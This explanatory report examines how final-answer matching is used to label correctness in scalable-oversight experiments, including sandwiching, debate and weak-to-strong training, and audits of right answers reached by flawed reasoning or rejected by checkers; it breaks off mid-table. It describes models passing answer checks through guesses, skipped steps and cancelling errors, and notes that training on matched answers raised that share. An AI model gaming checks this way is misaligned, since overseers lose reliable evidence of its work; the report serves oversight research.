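# Final-answer matching as a correctness label in mathematical oversight experiments

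## What does a matched final answer show about a solution?

Final-answer matching is a method for grading solutions to mathematics problems. A program compares the answer at the end of a solution with the answer key and marks the solution correct if the two agree, whatever the earlier lines contain. Developers of language models (AI systems that generate text) measure mathematical ability this way because it is fast and needs no human marker. AI safety researchers use the same mark to test whether a person or a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Their evidence that a method of supervision helps is often a difference between two counts of matched answers, so the strength of that evidence depends on what a match shows about a solution.

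### Problems with a single answer

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI introduced GSM8K, the easiest of the widely used problem sets, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. The set contains about 8,500 grade-school word problems, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing, and each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. One asks how many cookies each of 16 people gets if Beth bakes four batches of two dozen and shares them equally. The reference solution works through the arithmetic in sentences and ends with the final answer, 6, on its own line. Every answer is an integer, which makes grading simple. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, just tested whether the model's final answer and the reference answer were identical strings.

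MATH has harder problems, and its answers vary more in form. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, in seven subjects and at five levels of difficulty. An answer may be a fraction, a surd or a polynomial, and each reference solution puts it inside a box command in LaTeX, the typesetting language used in mathematics, so that a program can find it. The dataset also has formatting rules, such as writing probabilities as simplified fractions and polynomials in decreasing order of degree. Its grading ignores spaces and accepts answers with or without units, 0.5 for 1/2, and the factors of a polynomial in any order.

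Some researchers use problems from recent competitions, which a model is less likely to have met in training. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a favourite because every answer is an integer from 0 to 999, which leaves little room for dispute. The 2026 edition has two sets of 15 problems. Researchers at ETH Zurich and INSAIT, who run the evaluation platform MathArena and describe it in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), also use the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), but they had to drop some of its problems because those required a proof or a construction. Final-answer matching works only for problems whose answer is a number or an expression, since a proof has no final answer to compare with a key.

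By May 2026, according to *Beyond Benchmarks*, GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both AIME and HMMT, and the MathArena researchers concluded that such contests no longer separate the leading models. They still consider them useful for evaluating smaller models and for measuring the effect of new methods. Most oversight experiments have the second purpose.

### Why oversight researchers want an answer key

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at the task. If the supervisors in an experiment cannot tell good work from bad, someone else must, or nobody will learn whether the supervision worked.

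*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) adopts sandwiching, an approach Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The experimenter picks a task on which the model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts judge how well they did only at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model, and clinicians then assess the result.

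Experts are expensive, though, so Bowman and colleagues allowed experimenters to leave them out when a task has a test set with known answers, and to score the participants against the stored labels instead. Most later work has done this. Bowman and colleagues accepted that, without experts, the experiment doesn't measure the best performance that careful expert supervision could have reached. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also used stored labels in place of experts, and they replaced the human non-experts with weaker language models. Their nine tasks include a version of GSM8K in which the judge chooses between two answers, one of which is correct.

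An answer key thus lets an experimenter score a judge without being able to evaluate the solutions. Mathematical solutions also have visible steps that a judge can inspect, but marking those steps by hand requires annotators who can evaluate mathematical reasoning. Uesato and colleagues used only one dataset because of the large up-front cost of finding such annotators.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues studied how weak judges might evaluate stronger models when no ground truth exists. To test their method, however, they needed questions for which ground truth did exist. The answer key is separate from the method being tested, and any errors in it affect the conclusion about whether the method works.

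### One solution, three steps

The grading procedure extracts the final answer, normalises it and compares it with the reference answer. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues at Google published theirs in full with *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), the paper on Minerva, a language model with extra training on scientific and mathematical text.

An invented problem asks for the tangent of 30 degrees, and its answer key is √3/3. A model writes that the tangent is the sine over the cosine, that the sine is 1/2 and the cosine is √3/2, and that the final answer is x = 1/√3.

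1. Extract. The worked examples in Minerva's prompt all end with the same stock phrase, so the model tends to end its own solutions that way too. The checker searches for the phrase and takes out what follows it, "x = 1/√3".
2. Normalise. A list of rules strips away differences of presentation. The checker keeps only what stands after the last equals sign, deletes dollar signs and words such as "inches", and turns 1,000 into 1000. What remains is 1/√3.
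3. Compare. As strings, 1/√3 and √3/3 differ. The checker therefore hands both to SymPy, a program library for algebra, which subtracts one from the other and simplifies. The difference is zero and the solution gets its credit. Had the simplification taken longer than five seconds, the checker would have called the answers different.

An error at any step can cause a correct solution to be marked wrong, for instance when the model words its ending differently. To guard against this, MathArena asks the model to restate its answer if the parser finds a formatting error, and people review every case in which a language-model judge disagrees with the parser.

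A model could reach the same final answer through a false derivation. It might write that the tangent is the cosine over the sine, that the cosine of 30 degrees is 1/2, and that the sine is √3/2. All three statements are false, but their errors cancel and the quotient is again 1/√3. The checker gives the same verdict because none of its three steps uses anything above the final answer. This is by design. Lewkowycz and colleagues state that they count a solution as correct if its answer matches, regardless of the quality of the reasoning before it.

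### The face-mask problem

Uesato and colleagues give a real example. Tyrion changes his face mask two times every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days? The model multiplies 3 by 2 and gets 6 masks a day. It then writes that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day", that "there are 2 days in a day", and that 6 times 2 is 12. The answer key also gives 12, so the solution is marked correct.

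The researchers call this example "lemon-picked", meaning that they chose it for being bad. Even so, its arithmetic is right, and a charitable reader could attribute the problem to wording. Whether it counts as a reasoning error depends on the annotators' instructions. Uesato and colleagues told their annotators to flag "a step where the information expressed is incorrect", or one that the solver would have to undo to reach the right solution. The face-mask solution meets the first criterion because it describes a day with two days in it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had annotators look for four kinds of flaw (missing steps, faulty logic, miscalculation, misunderstood concepts) but let them disregard minor errors that do not affect the answer. The face-mask solution might well pass under that rule. A solution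 that gives its answer without the essential steps would fail under Wang and colleagues' rule, but it need not contain a false statement for Uesato and colleagues' annotators to flag.

So there are two things that an experiment might mean to measure. *Answer correctness* means that the final answer is mathematically right. *Soundness* means that the final answer is right and every step leading to it is valid. Whichever of them the experimenter is after is the target, and a mark can only be an error relative to a target. With a correct key, a credited solution falls into one of these cells:

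| Credited solution | Target: answer correctness | Target: soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Every step valid | True positive | True positive |
| At least one invalid step (face masks) | True positive | False positive |

Accepting the face-mask solution is correct if the label measures answer correctness and an error if it measures soundness. The same applies to rejections. If a model reaches the right number by bad steps and writes it in a form that the checker cannot parse, the rejection is a false negative for answer correctness but a correct verdict on soundness.

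Whether answer correctness or soundness is the better target depends on the setting. Uesato and colleagues argue that final answers suffice where users can easily validate them, and that steps matter in settings such as education, where a student needs the explanation. From a safety perspective, they care most about errors that an easy check would miss. Oversight experiments mostly represent situations in which nobody has an answer key and the supervisor can judge only the argument, so soundness is the more natural target for many of them, even when they report answer correctness.

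A match is still some evidence about the steps. Uesato and colleagues expect correct answers and correct steps to go together more closely in mathematics than elsewhere, since a wrong step usually spoils the answer. The strength of this evidence depends partly on the answer format. A blind guess succeeds one time in a thousand on an AIME problem and half the time on a question with two options. However, models rarely guess blindly. A model that works out a few small cases, spots the pattern and asserts that it always holds will often reach the right integer without the part of the argument that made the problem hard, and an answer-only competition will still give it full credit.

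### Two fractions with one name

Papers on this subject report a "false positive rate", but they do not all use the same denominator. In statistics, the term means the share of bad cases that are accepted, which here is the share of solutions missing the target that the checker credits. Lewkowycz and colleagues and Wang and colleagues use it for the share of solutions with a matching answer that have flawed reasoning. Uesato and colleagues also compute this second fraction but call it the trace error rate. This report calls it the "flawed share" and uses "false positive rate" only in its statistical sense.

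The difference is large. This example uses 100 invented solutions from a strong solver and 100 from a weak one. The target is soundness, and the checker never rejects a sound solution.

| | Strong solver | Weak solver |
|---|---|---|
| Credited and sound | 72 | 18 |
| Credited but unsound | 8 | 2 |
| Not credited (all unsound) | 20 | 80 |
| Flawed share | 8 of 80 = 10% | 2 of 20 = 10% |
| False positive rate | 8 of 28 = 29% | 2 of 82 = 2.4% |

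Both solvers have a flawed share of 10% among their credited solutions, but the checker passes more than a quarter of the strong solver's unsound work and hardly any of the weak solver's. If *c* is the share of solutions credited, *f* is the flawed share, and every sound solution is credited, the statistical false positive rate is *fc* / (*fc* + 1 − *c*). Treating a published 10% flawed share as this rate would give a figure almost three times too low for the strong solver and four times too high for the weak one.

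A reader can use the flawed share to judge how far to trust a solution that has passed. Comparing two supervision methods depends on the false positive rate, which measures how easily bad work gets through. If the target is answer correctness instead, and the key is right, both fractions in this example are zero.

### What the label does in an experiment

Oversight researchers use matched answers in several kinds of experiment:

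- A reward-model comparison trains models to score solutions, some from feedback on the final result only (outcome supervision) and others from feedback on each step (process supervision), and asks which of them selects better solutions.
- In debate, two models argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge. In consultancy, the usual baseline for debate, a single model argues for one answer, often a wrong one that the experimenters have assigned to it, while the judge asks questions.
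- Weak-to-strong training, in the definition given in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), trains a strong model on labels from a weaker one.
- Reinforcement learning on matched answers rewards a model for solutions that the checker credits. In one simple version, which produced the face-mask solution, the model generates many attempts at each problem and then trains on those that reached the right answer.

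Researchers can use the matched answer in these experiments both as a score to report and as a signal for training a model. Kenton and colleagues use it only as a score in their debate experiments. The dataset's labels show how often the judge picked the right answer, and no model trains on the outcome, so a mistaken label misstates the judge's accuracy but doesn't change any model. A mistaken label in training also teaches the model that a derivation like Tyrion's is good work.

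In the paper that introduced GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues used final-answer matching both to train a verifier (an early reward model) and to evaluate it. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each one solely by whether it reached the correct final answer, and trained the verifier to predict those labels. The verifier then ranked 100 solutions to each test problem, and the top one counted as a success if its final answer was correct. They warned that some solutions would reach the right answer through flawed reasoning and so enter the training data as false positives. Their test score could not measure how much these false positives harmed the verifier, because choosing a flawed solution with the right answer still counted as a success.

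## How often does a right answer rest on wrong reasoning?

Someone has to read the credited solutions to count the unsound ones. Lewkowycz and colleagues did this for Minerva in 2022, and Wang and colleagues did it in 2025 for newer models and harder problems. In both audits, the share of unsound solutions was highest on the hardest problems.

### Minerva's solutions to MATH

Lewkowycz and colleagues read the answers that a mid-sized version of Minerva, with 62 billion parameters, gave to 100 random questions from MATH, 20 at each difficulty level.

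| Difficulty level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed share | under 5% | 10% | under 5% | 15% | 30% | 8% |

The average weights each level by how often the model got the answer right there, so the easy levels dominate it. The researchers considered 8% low. The samples are small, though. Every share is a multiple of 5%, which suggests 20 credited solutions per level. If so, the 30% at level 5 is six solutions out of 20, which is compatible with a true share between about 12% and 54%.

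The 8% applies when Minerva gives one answer per question. Lewkowycz and colleagues also sampled 256 answers per question. The model scored 43.4% under majority voting, which takes the most common final answer, and 84.5% under pass@256, which needs only one matching answer among the 256. Lucky answers should be concentrated in the problems solved under pass@256 but not under majority voting, because the model usually gave some other answer to those.

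About 2,000 of the 5,000 test problems passed only under pass@256. On 270 of them, exactly one of the 256 samples had the right answer, and the researchers read 25 of those samples. Eleven were correct, and four more had correct reasoning but applied formulas without explaining them. Four contained a minor mistake, four used a plainly wrong method, and two were flawed solutions to problems with a diagram, which the model received only as drawing code.

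From this, the researchers estimated the flawed share at roughly 30% and corrected the score. They kept 92% of the 43 points from majority voting and 70% of the other 41, for a total of about 68%. The paper's appendix gives 65% for the same calculation. They consider 68% a lower bound because they looked where they expected the most flaws. On 90% of the problems that the model passed, more than one sample had the right answer.

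### Wang and colleagues' audit

Wang and colleagues tested three general-purpose Llama models from Meta, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and three Qwen2.5-Math models from Alibaba, with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters and extra training in mathematics. They used 100 random problems from MATH (MATH100), all 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, and 100 random problems from the part of Omni-MATH, an olympiad benchmark, that a rule-based checker can grade (Omni-MATH100). In the main experiments, the model wrote up to 256 solutions to each problem and a reward model selected one. Annotators read the selected solution if its answer matched the answer key.

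The annotators looked for the four kinds of flaw already described. They were instructed to count an unjustified assumption as a logical error, and they treated a solution as sound if the model corrected its own mistake.

The share of right answers that rested on flawed reasoning depended on both the solver and the problems. On AIME, the Llama models had a much higher share than the Qwen models, regardless of which got more answers right. Even the 70-billion-parameter Llama had a higher share than the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, because it skipped steps and made logical errors more often. For the largest Qwen model, the share was higher on AIME than on MATH100, and highest on Omni-MATH100.

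Flawed solutions also tended to be long. On MATH100, they were on average 63% longer than the average for all solutions with a right answer, and even the shortest was above that average. But length does not explain the whole pattern. Flawed solutions were shorter on Omni-MATH100 than on AIME, even though they made up a larger share there.

Wang and colleagues report AIME results for two small models. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct got 27.8% of the answers right, and 16.0% of those right answers came with flawed reasoning. Oat-Zero, a model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning on matched answers, got 30.0% right, of which 25.9% came with flawed reasoning. On 90 problems, these percentages correspond to 4 flawed solutions out of 25 and 7 out of 27. Oat-Zero therefore leads 27 to 25 on matched answers but trails 20 to 21 on sound solutions. Both margins are too small to show which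 model is better, but the example shows how easily a small difference can reverse depending on whether matched answers or sound solutions are counted.

Wang and colleagues found that drawing more samples did not close the gap between accuracy by matched answers and accuracy by human reading, although it gives the reward model more sound solutions to choose from. They varied the number of samples, N, for the two largest models on AIME. They also varied it on MATH100 for two smaller models, using search methods that build a solution step by step. Both measures of accuracy generally rose with N.

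*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* uses programming tasks, where tests with limited coverage serve as the answer key, to explain why resampling can raise accuracy only to a certain point. If a verifier sometimes accepts bad solutions, drawing more solutions does not lower its probability of accepting one.

Wang and colleagues also compared Best-of-N with pass@N for the largest Qwen model on AIME. Pass@N was far ahead when solutions were scored by matching final answers, but its lead was much smaller when people read the solutions, because many of the additional problems counted as solved had only flawed solutions. This agrees with what Lewkowycz and colleagues found in 2022. Researchers often treat pass@N as the score that a perfect selector could reach, but answer matching can overstate that score when the goal is a sound solution, because even a perfect selector can't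 pick a sound solution that the model never wrote.

### How bad reasoning reaches a right answer

The simplest route is a guess. The odds depend on how many answers are possible, and they improve quickly once the solver knows something about the problem:

| Answer format | Blind guess | With one partial result |
|---|---|---|
| Five options | 20% | 33% after ruling out two options |
| Last digit of a number (0 to 9) | 10% | 50% if the number is a power of 24, which always ends in 4 or 6 |
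| AIME integer (0 to 999) | 0.1% | 1.2% if the answer must be a multiple of 12 |

Repeated sampling helps too: 256 independent blind guesses at an AIME answer would include the right one about 23% of the time.

The AIME format therefore protects well against a single blind guess, but models can skip the reasoning in other ways. In one problem from Wang and colleagues' audit, S(n) is the number of elements that two equal-sized subsets of the numbers 1 to n share, summed over all such pairs of subsets. The task is to write S(2022)/S(2021) as a fraction p/q in lowest terms and give the last three digits of p + q.

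The 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote seven headed steps describing what a solver should do, calculated nothing, and gave the correct answer, 245. Wang and colleagues classified this as a jump in reasoning. A blind guess is unlikely to produce 245, and the problem comes from a published contest older than the model, so the model may have seen the answer in training, although the audit doesn't establish this.

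Pattern spotting would also give the right answer to this problem. The first four values of S(n), counted by hand, are 1, 4, 18 and 80. Dividing them by 1, 2, 3 and 4 gives 1, 2, 6 and 20, the numbers down the middle of Pascal's triangle. A solver who assumes that the pattern continues gets a ratio of 4044 × 4041 to 2021², and from that the answer 245. The formula is correct, but the solver has checked it only up to n = 4.

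Unproved assumptions are common in solutions to problems that ask for a maximum. One of Wang and colleagues' examples asks for the largest value of |a| + |b| + |c| when |ax² + bx + c| is at most 1 for every x from 0 to 1. A Qwen model assumed that the polynomial equals 1 at both ends of the interval and −1 in the middle, solved for the coefficients 8, −8 and 1, and answered 17. It then checked that this polynomial satisfies the condition and declared 17 the maximum, but the check proves only that 17 is possible, not that larger values are impossible.

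The model's answer of 17 was right, but it omitted the short argument that makes 17 an upper bound. If f is the polynomial, then a = 2f(0) + 2f(1) − 4f(½) and b = 4f(½) − 3f(0) − f(1). Since each value of f lies between −1 and 1, |a| and |b| are at most 8 and |c| is at most 1, so |a| + |b| + |c| is at most 17.

Errors can also cancel. One of the Minerva problems asks for sin(arcsin 0.4 + arcsin 0.5) × sin(arcsin 0.5 − arcsin 0.4). Minerva replaced the factors with 0.9 and 0.1, as though the sine of a sum were the sum of the sines, and got 0.09. The correct factors are about 0.805 and 0.112, but their product is also 0.09. The false rule gives the right answer to every problem of this form, because sin(x + y) sin(x − y) always equals (sin x + sin y)(sin x − sin y).

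Sometimes a model reaches the right answer by coincidence. Minerva was asked how many integers from 25 to 250 are not perfect cubes. It cubed 25 and 250, took rough logarithms of the results, and concluded from 7 − 4 + 1 that the list contains four cubes. The list does contain four (27, 64, 125 and 216), so Minerva's final answer of 222 matched the answer key.

Finally, an error may not change the requested quantity. A Qwen model needed the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. It gave the sum as 3.318 when it is about 3.847, but the whole-number part is 3 either way. Another problem was to find the last digit of the superfactorial of 4, defined as a tower of 24s with 24 levels. The model built a tower with only four levels. The last digit depends only on whether the exponent is even, which it is in both towers, so the answer of 6 was right. A last digit, a remainder or a rounded value keeps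 little of the information in a calculation, so many errors don't change it.

### Harder problems and stronger solvers

These routes help explain why the flawed share increases with difficulty even if unsound solutions are no more likely to reach the right answer. Suppose a model solves a share *s* of problems soundly, and a share *g* of its unsound solutions reach the right answer, so *g* is the false positive rate from the previous section. The flawed share is then (1 − *s*)*g* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*g*). With *g* fixed at 6%, a model that solves 80% of the problems soundly has a flawed share of 1.5%. The flawed share rises to 19% if the model solves 20% soundly, and to 53% if it solves 5% soundly.

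The same formula predicts that the flawed share should fall as models improve on a fixed set of problems, and the limited evidence is consistent with this. The final version of the audit by Wang and colleagues added a long-reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before writing its answer. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B is a Llama model that DeepSeek trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. For each AIME problem, Wang and colleagues sampled 64 solutions, chose a final answer by a vote weighted by a reward model's scores, and kept the highest-scoring solution with that answer. The final answer was right on 69 problems, and annotators found faulty steps in two of those 69 solutions.

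The table compares this result with those for the two small models, using counts calculated from the published percentages. The last column assumes that the checker rejected no sound solutions.

| Model on 90 AIME problems | Credited | Flawed | Flawed share | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 25 | 4 | 16% | 4 of 69 = 6% |
| Oat-Zero (trained on matched answers) | 27 | 7 | 26% | 7 of 70 = 10% |
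| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 69 | 2 | 3% | 2 of 23 = 9% |

The flawed share is far lower for the long-reasoning model, but the false positive rate, on which comparisons of supervision methods depend, is no lower than for the small models. The counts are too small to say more (2 of 23 is compatible with any rate from 1% to 28%), but they don't suggest that the checker has become better at rejecting the flawed solutions that remain.

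The count of two flawed solutions may also be too low. The annotators read only the answer that the model wrote after its long reasoning, and a large proportion of these answers left out critical details, which made the steps hard to verify. Read literally, the audit's rule on missing steps would count such answers as flawed. In the two flagged cases, the long reasoning was correct and the errors appeared only in the written answer, so a supervisor who saw only that answer would be judging a flawed summary of correct reasoning.

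So the gap between right answers and sound solutions has probably narrowed on contest problems that current models mostly solve. The formula gives no reason to expect the same on problems at the edge of a model's ability, which matter most for oversight.

Researchers increasingly grade the argument as well as the answer on such problems. *ComBench* (2026), which covers olympiad combinatorics, uses a program to test whether the object a model constructs has the required properties, and separately uses a language model with a rubric to grade the proof. This design would expose the flaw in the polynomial solution above, in which the model constructs an example that reaches 17 but never shows that 17 is the maximum.

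### How far annotators agree on what counts as a flaw

All these figures depend on how strict the reader is. Wang and colleagues do not report how often two of their annotators agreed, but the 25 Minerva solutions give an idea of how much the rule matters. Lewkowycz and colleagues sorted them into categories, so the 30% estimate and the correction to pass@256 can be redone under different rules:

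| What counts as a flaw | Flawed, of 25 | Corrected pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong method or failed diagram problem | 6 (24%) | 71% |
| Minor mistakes as well | 10 (40%) | 64% |
| Unexplained steps as well | 14 (56%) | 58% |

The published figure of roughly 30% lies between the first two rows. The rows differ only in the rule for the extra problems credited by pass@256. A stricter reader would presumably also find more than 8% of the majority-vote solutions flawed, which would lower the last two scores further.

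Assigning a solution to a category also takes judgment. Lewkowycz and colleagues list the arcsine solution as correct but unexplained, which is defensible because every equation Minerva wrote is true. Readers have to infer the false rule from how the factors change between lines. A reader who infers it will call the solution unsound, while one who doesn't will see a skipped step that a knowledgeable solver could fill in.

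Wang and colleagues' allowance for minor errors raises a similar difficulty. The audit's example of a calculation error, the sum given as 3.318, does not change the answer. The annotators evidently did not consider this error minor, but another annotator could follow the same instructions and accept it.

Other research groups define flawed reasoning differently. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) instructs a language model to mark a solution as flawed if any step is invalid or unsupported, and it lists guessing and skipped steps among the flaws. It makes no exception for errors that don't change the final answer.

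*Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) uses more lenient criteria than Wang and colleagues in one respect, because it does not count assumptions as errors. The researchers reread by hand a sample of 90 solutions by the 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had the right answer but contained a step that an automatic evaluator had flagged as faulty. They counted clear mathematical or logical errors and unjustified statements that could be false. Wang and colleagues count unjustified assumptions as logical errors, which made up the majority of the flaws in their audit, so this difference could change the flawed share considerably.

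Graders seem to agree more when they judge a whole proof than when they look for any flaw. In *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026), an automated judge scored proofs out of 7 and counted 5 or more as solved. It tolerated small local defects but failed proofs with missing cases or gaps in steps the argument depends on. International Mathematical Olympiad medallists then regraded 50 of the proofs without seeing the judge's scores. They gave the same score to 30 proofs and agreed with the judge on whether 48 counted as solved. Wherever they differed, the judge had been harsher.

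The medallists worked on separate sets of proofs, so the result gives little information about how often two human experts would agree. The researchers also chose fixed numbers of proofs at selected scores, with none between 0 and 5, so the sample leaves out the half-finished arguments that are probably hardest to grade.

Automated graders can also be too generous. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) examines 50 solutions on which at least two runs of its grader differed from the expert score by two points or more. The grader tended to reward sophisticated frameworks and technical vocabulary without checking that the framework applied. For example, it gave high marks to an elaborate argument that assigns heights to points on paths but never verifies that the paths do not cross, which the proof requires.

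Finding an isolated flaw in a solution with the right answer is harder still. Wang and colleagues collected 453 solutions that people had checked for flaws and asked several language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, to identify the flawed ones. None did so satisfactorily. *EngTrace* (2025), which covers engineering problems, combined an arithmetic check with a language-model judge that looks for missing intermediate results. Together they found fewer than half of the flawed steps in solutions with correct answers. Automatic checks like these are therefore likely to underestimate the share of correct answers that come with flawed reasoning, unless false alarms offset the flaws they miss.

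## How often does grading reject a right answer or rely on a wrong key?

Wang and colleagues' annotators read only solutions that the checker had marked correct, so their audit could not find right answers that the checker had rejected. Rejecting a right answer is an error even for an experimenter who cares only about answer correctness, and so is relying on a wrong key. The error rates below count a verdict as wrong when it misjudges whether the final answer is correct.

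The error rates depend heavily on the form of the answer. An AIME answer is an integer below 1,000, so a grading program has little left to do once it finds the answer. MATH answers include fractions, surds and intervals, and some larger collections of training problems have answers in words.

### Finding the answer

A checker needs a rule for finding the final answer in a response. Lewkowycz and colleagues searched for a fixed phrase, while many later checkers look for LaTeX's box command. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) told the model to put its final result in a box, and their rule-based checker reads the last box in the response. A cruder rule takes the last number. If a solution to the GSM8K cookie problem ended with "each person gets 6 cookies, which uses up all 4 batches", that rule would extract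 4 instead of 6.

Some checkers don't search a response for the answer and must be given the answer alone. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested several checkers on rewritten copies of answer keys. When the answer was in a box, one checker accepted none of the copies, another 8% and a third 75%. When "The answer is" came before the key, acceptance was between 28% and 49%. Xin reasonably treats these as differences in the input each program is designed to take, not as defects. But if an experimenter uses one of these checkers without knowing what input it requires, it will still reject right answers.

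Sometimes a model reaches its length limit before giving a final answer, and the checker marks the solution wrong. That verdict is strictly correct, but it makes the score depend on the length limit as well as on the model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of automatic checking, cites a finding that the extraction method alone can change a score on MATH by up to 10 points.

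### Normalising it

The checker then tries to remove formatting, but it can remove too little. Xin found that Math-Verify, Hugging Face's answer-checking library, accepts ½ written as a LaTeX fraction but rejects the same fraction followed by a full stop or a line break. When Xin set the library to read plain expressions, it also rejected `\dfrac{1}{2}`, which differs from `\frac{1}{2}` only in being displayed larger.

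*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also compared five checkers and found that the one from the Qwen2.5 project tends to lose information, such as the exponent in a². The checker rejects a right answer if it loses the exponent only in the response, and it could accept a wrong answer of *a* if it loses the exponent in the key too.

Units are difficult for the same reason. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives "3 hours" and "180 minutes" as equal answers that rule-based checkers struggle to match. A checker that deletes the unit words would compare 3 with 180 and reject the match. It would also treat "3 minutes" as equal to "3 hours", so a rule that accepts answers with a missing unit also accepts answers with the wrong one.

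The answer key needs to be parsed as carefully as the response. He and colleagues found that parsing the key directly can alter the expression, and that wrapping it in a box first is crucial. Their final checker first tests whether the two answers match as strings. If they don't, it calls Math-Verify's own comparison, then makes a last attempt after boxing the key.

### Testing whether two answers are equal

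Cai and colleagues give an example of how string comparison fails. In the problem, each of seven islands independently has treasure with probability 1/5, and the task is to find the probability that exactly four have it. The key is 448/15625 and the model answered 0.028672, which is exactly equal. An exact-match check rejected the answer, and a numerical comparison accepted it.

Numerical comparison needs a tolerance, since a model may write 0.33333 for 1/3. Xin tested a reference checker that tries string comparison, then numbers, then algebra, and allows numbers to differ by one part in 10,000. With that tolerance, the checker accepts 10,001 when the key is 10,000. It accepted every answer that was off by one when the key was 10,000 or more, and rejected every such answer when the key was smaller. AIME answers never exceed 999, so they can't trigger this error, but a counting problem with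 the answer 2¹⁵ can.

A program can use algebra to match equivalent answers such as √3/3 and 1/√3 if it can parse both. Xin's reference checker crashed on all 634 rewritten answers in set notation and on all 2,062 fractions that were not in lowest terms. It accepted every right answer on which it returned a verdict, so its false negatives were all parsing failures. A program that reports a crash as "wrong" would hide the cause of these errors. He and colleagues dropped another checker, PRIME, partly because it sometimes stalled.

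Recognizing that two answers are equal sometimes also requires the problem statement. Huang and colleagues point out that 0.5π and 90° can be the same answer in a geometry problem. An algebra program given only the two expressions compares 1.57 with 90 and treats them as different.

### What checkers do to real solutions

Huang and colleagues took 1,000 problems from each of four collections used for reinforcement learning, including MATH, and sampled two responses to each problem, which gave 8,000 responses. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each response agreed with the key. On 1,000 of the responses, its verdicts agreed closely with human verdicts (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.93). The researchers then ran three popular rule-based checkers on the responses of the strongest solver, a 32-billion-parameter model that imitates DeepSeek-R1.

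More than 99% of the answers each checker credited were right. Recall, the share of right answers that a checker credits, was lower. Huang and colleagues report an average of 86%, or a false negative rate of 14%. Recall fell to 78% on the hardest collection and below 60% on general science questions.

At 86% recall and 99% precision, the false positive rate is about 3.5% for a solver that gets 80% of its answers right and about 0.4% for one that gets 30% right. Measured against answer correctness, almost all of these checkers' errors are therefore rejections of correct answers.

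Huang and colleagues also found that Math-Verify's recall was lower for the two strong long-reasoning models (92% on average) than for the weaker ones. They attribute this to the harder problems that only strong models solve, which tend to have more complicated answers. A checker that rejects a larger share of the stronger solver's correct answers will understate that solver's lead.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, examined only rejected answers. They had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer each of the more than 250,000 problems in Big-Math-RL-Verified four times, and kept the 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer but that the PRIME checker had marked wrong. Two language models reviewed each of these, and Xu and colleagues counted as right the 87,000 (38.5%) that both models accepted. They then reviewed 200 of the 87,000 by hand and found one mistake.

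The 38.5% is the share of rejected answers that were right. Their abstract wrongly describes it as "over 38% of model-generated responses" suffering from false negatives, and Xin wrongly cites a false negative rate "near 38%", which would be a share of right answers. Four responses to each of 250,000 problems make a million responses. If the checker correctly credited every response outside the 226,000, the false negative rate would be 87,000 out of 861,000, or about 10%. The rate is higher if some of those other responses were wrong or had no box, so 10% is roughly a minimum.

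The two quantities can differ this much because a strong solver leaves few wrong answers for the checker to reject. Suppose a checker rejects 14% of right answers and all wrong ones. If the solver is right 80% of the time, 36% of the rejected answers are right, but if it is right 40% of the time, only 9% are. Huang and colleagues also tested judges on answers that Math-Verify had not credited, and their data give a similar spread. The precision of their random baseline, which estimates the share of those answers that were right, was 24% on MATH and 7% on another collection.

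Xu and colleagues also had a language model sort the false negatives by cause. Most often, the key or the response contained words instead of a bare expression. Formatting differences came next, such as missing spaces or a different style of bracket, followed by differences in notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other. More than half of the rejected answers from one source, a set of Chinese school problems, were right.

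False negatives also seem to cluster by problem. If the key has an awkward form, every attempt at that problem may fail for the same reason, and more samples won't average out the error. Gupta and Joshi cite an intraclass correlation of 0.53 between checker failures on eight attempts at the same problem, although shared difficulty may explain part of it.

Cai and colleagues made the most direct comparison between a rule-based checker and a model judge, running both on one model's answers to 500 MATH problems.

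| Of 500 answers | Rule-based checker | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Right but rejected | 52 (10.4%) | 81 (16.2%) |
| Wrong but accepted | 0 | 168 (33.6%) |

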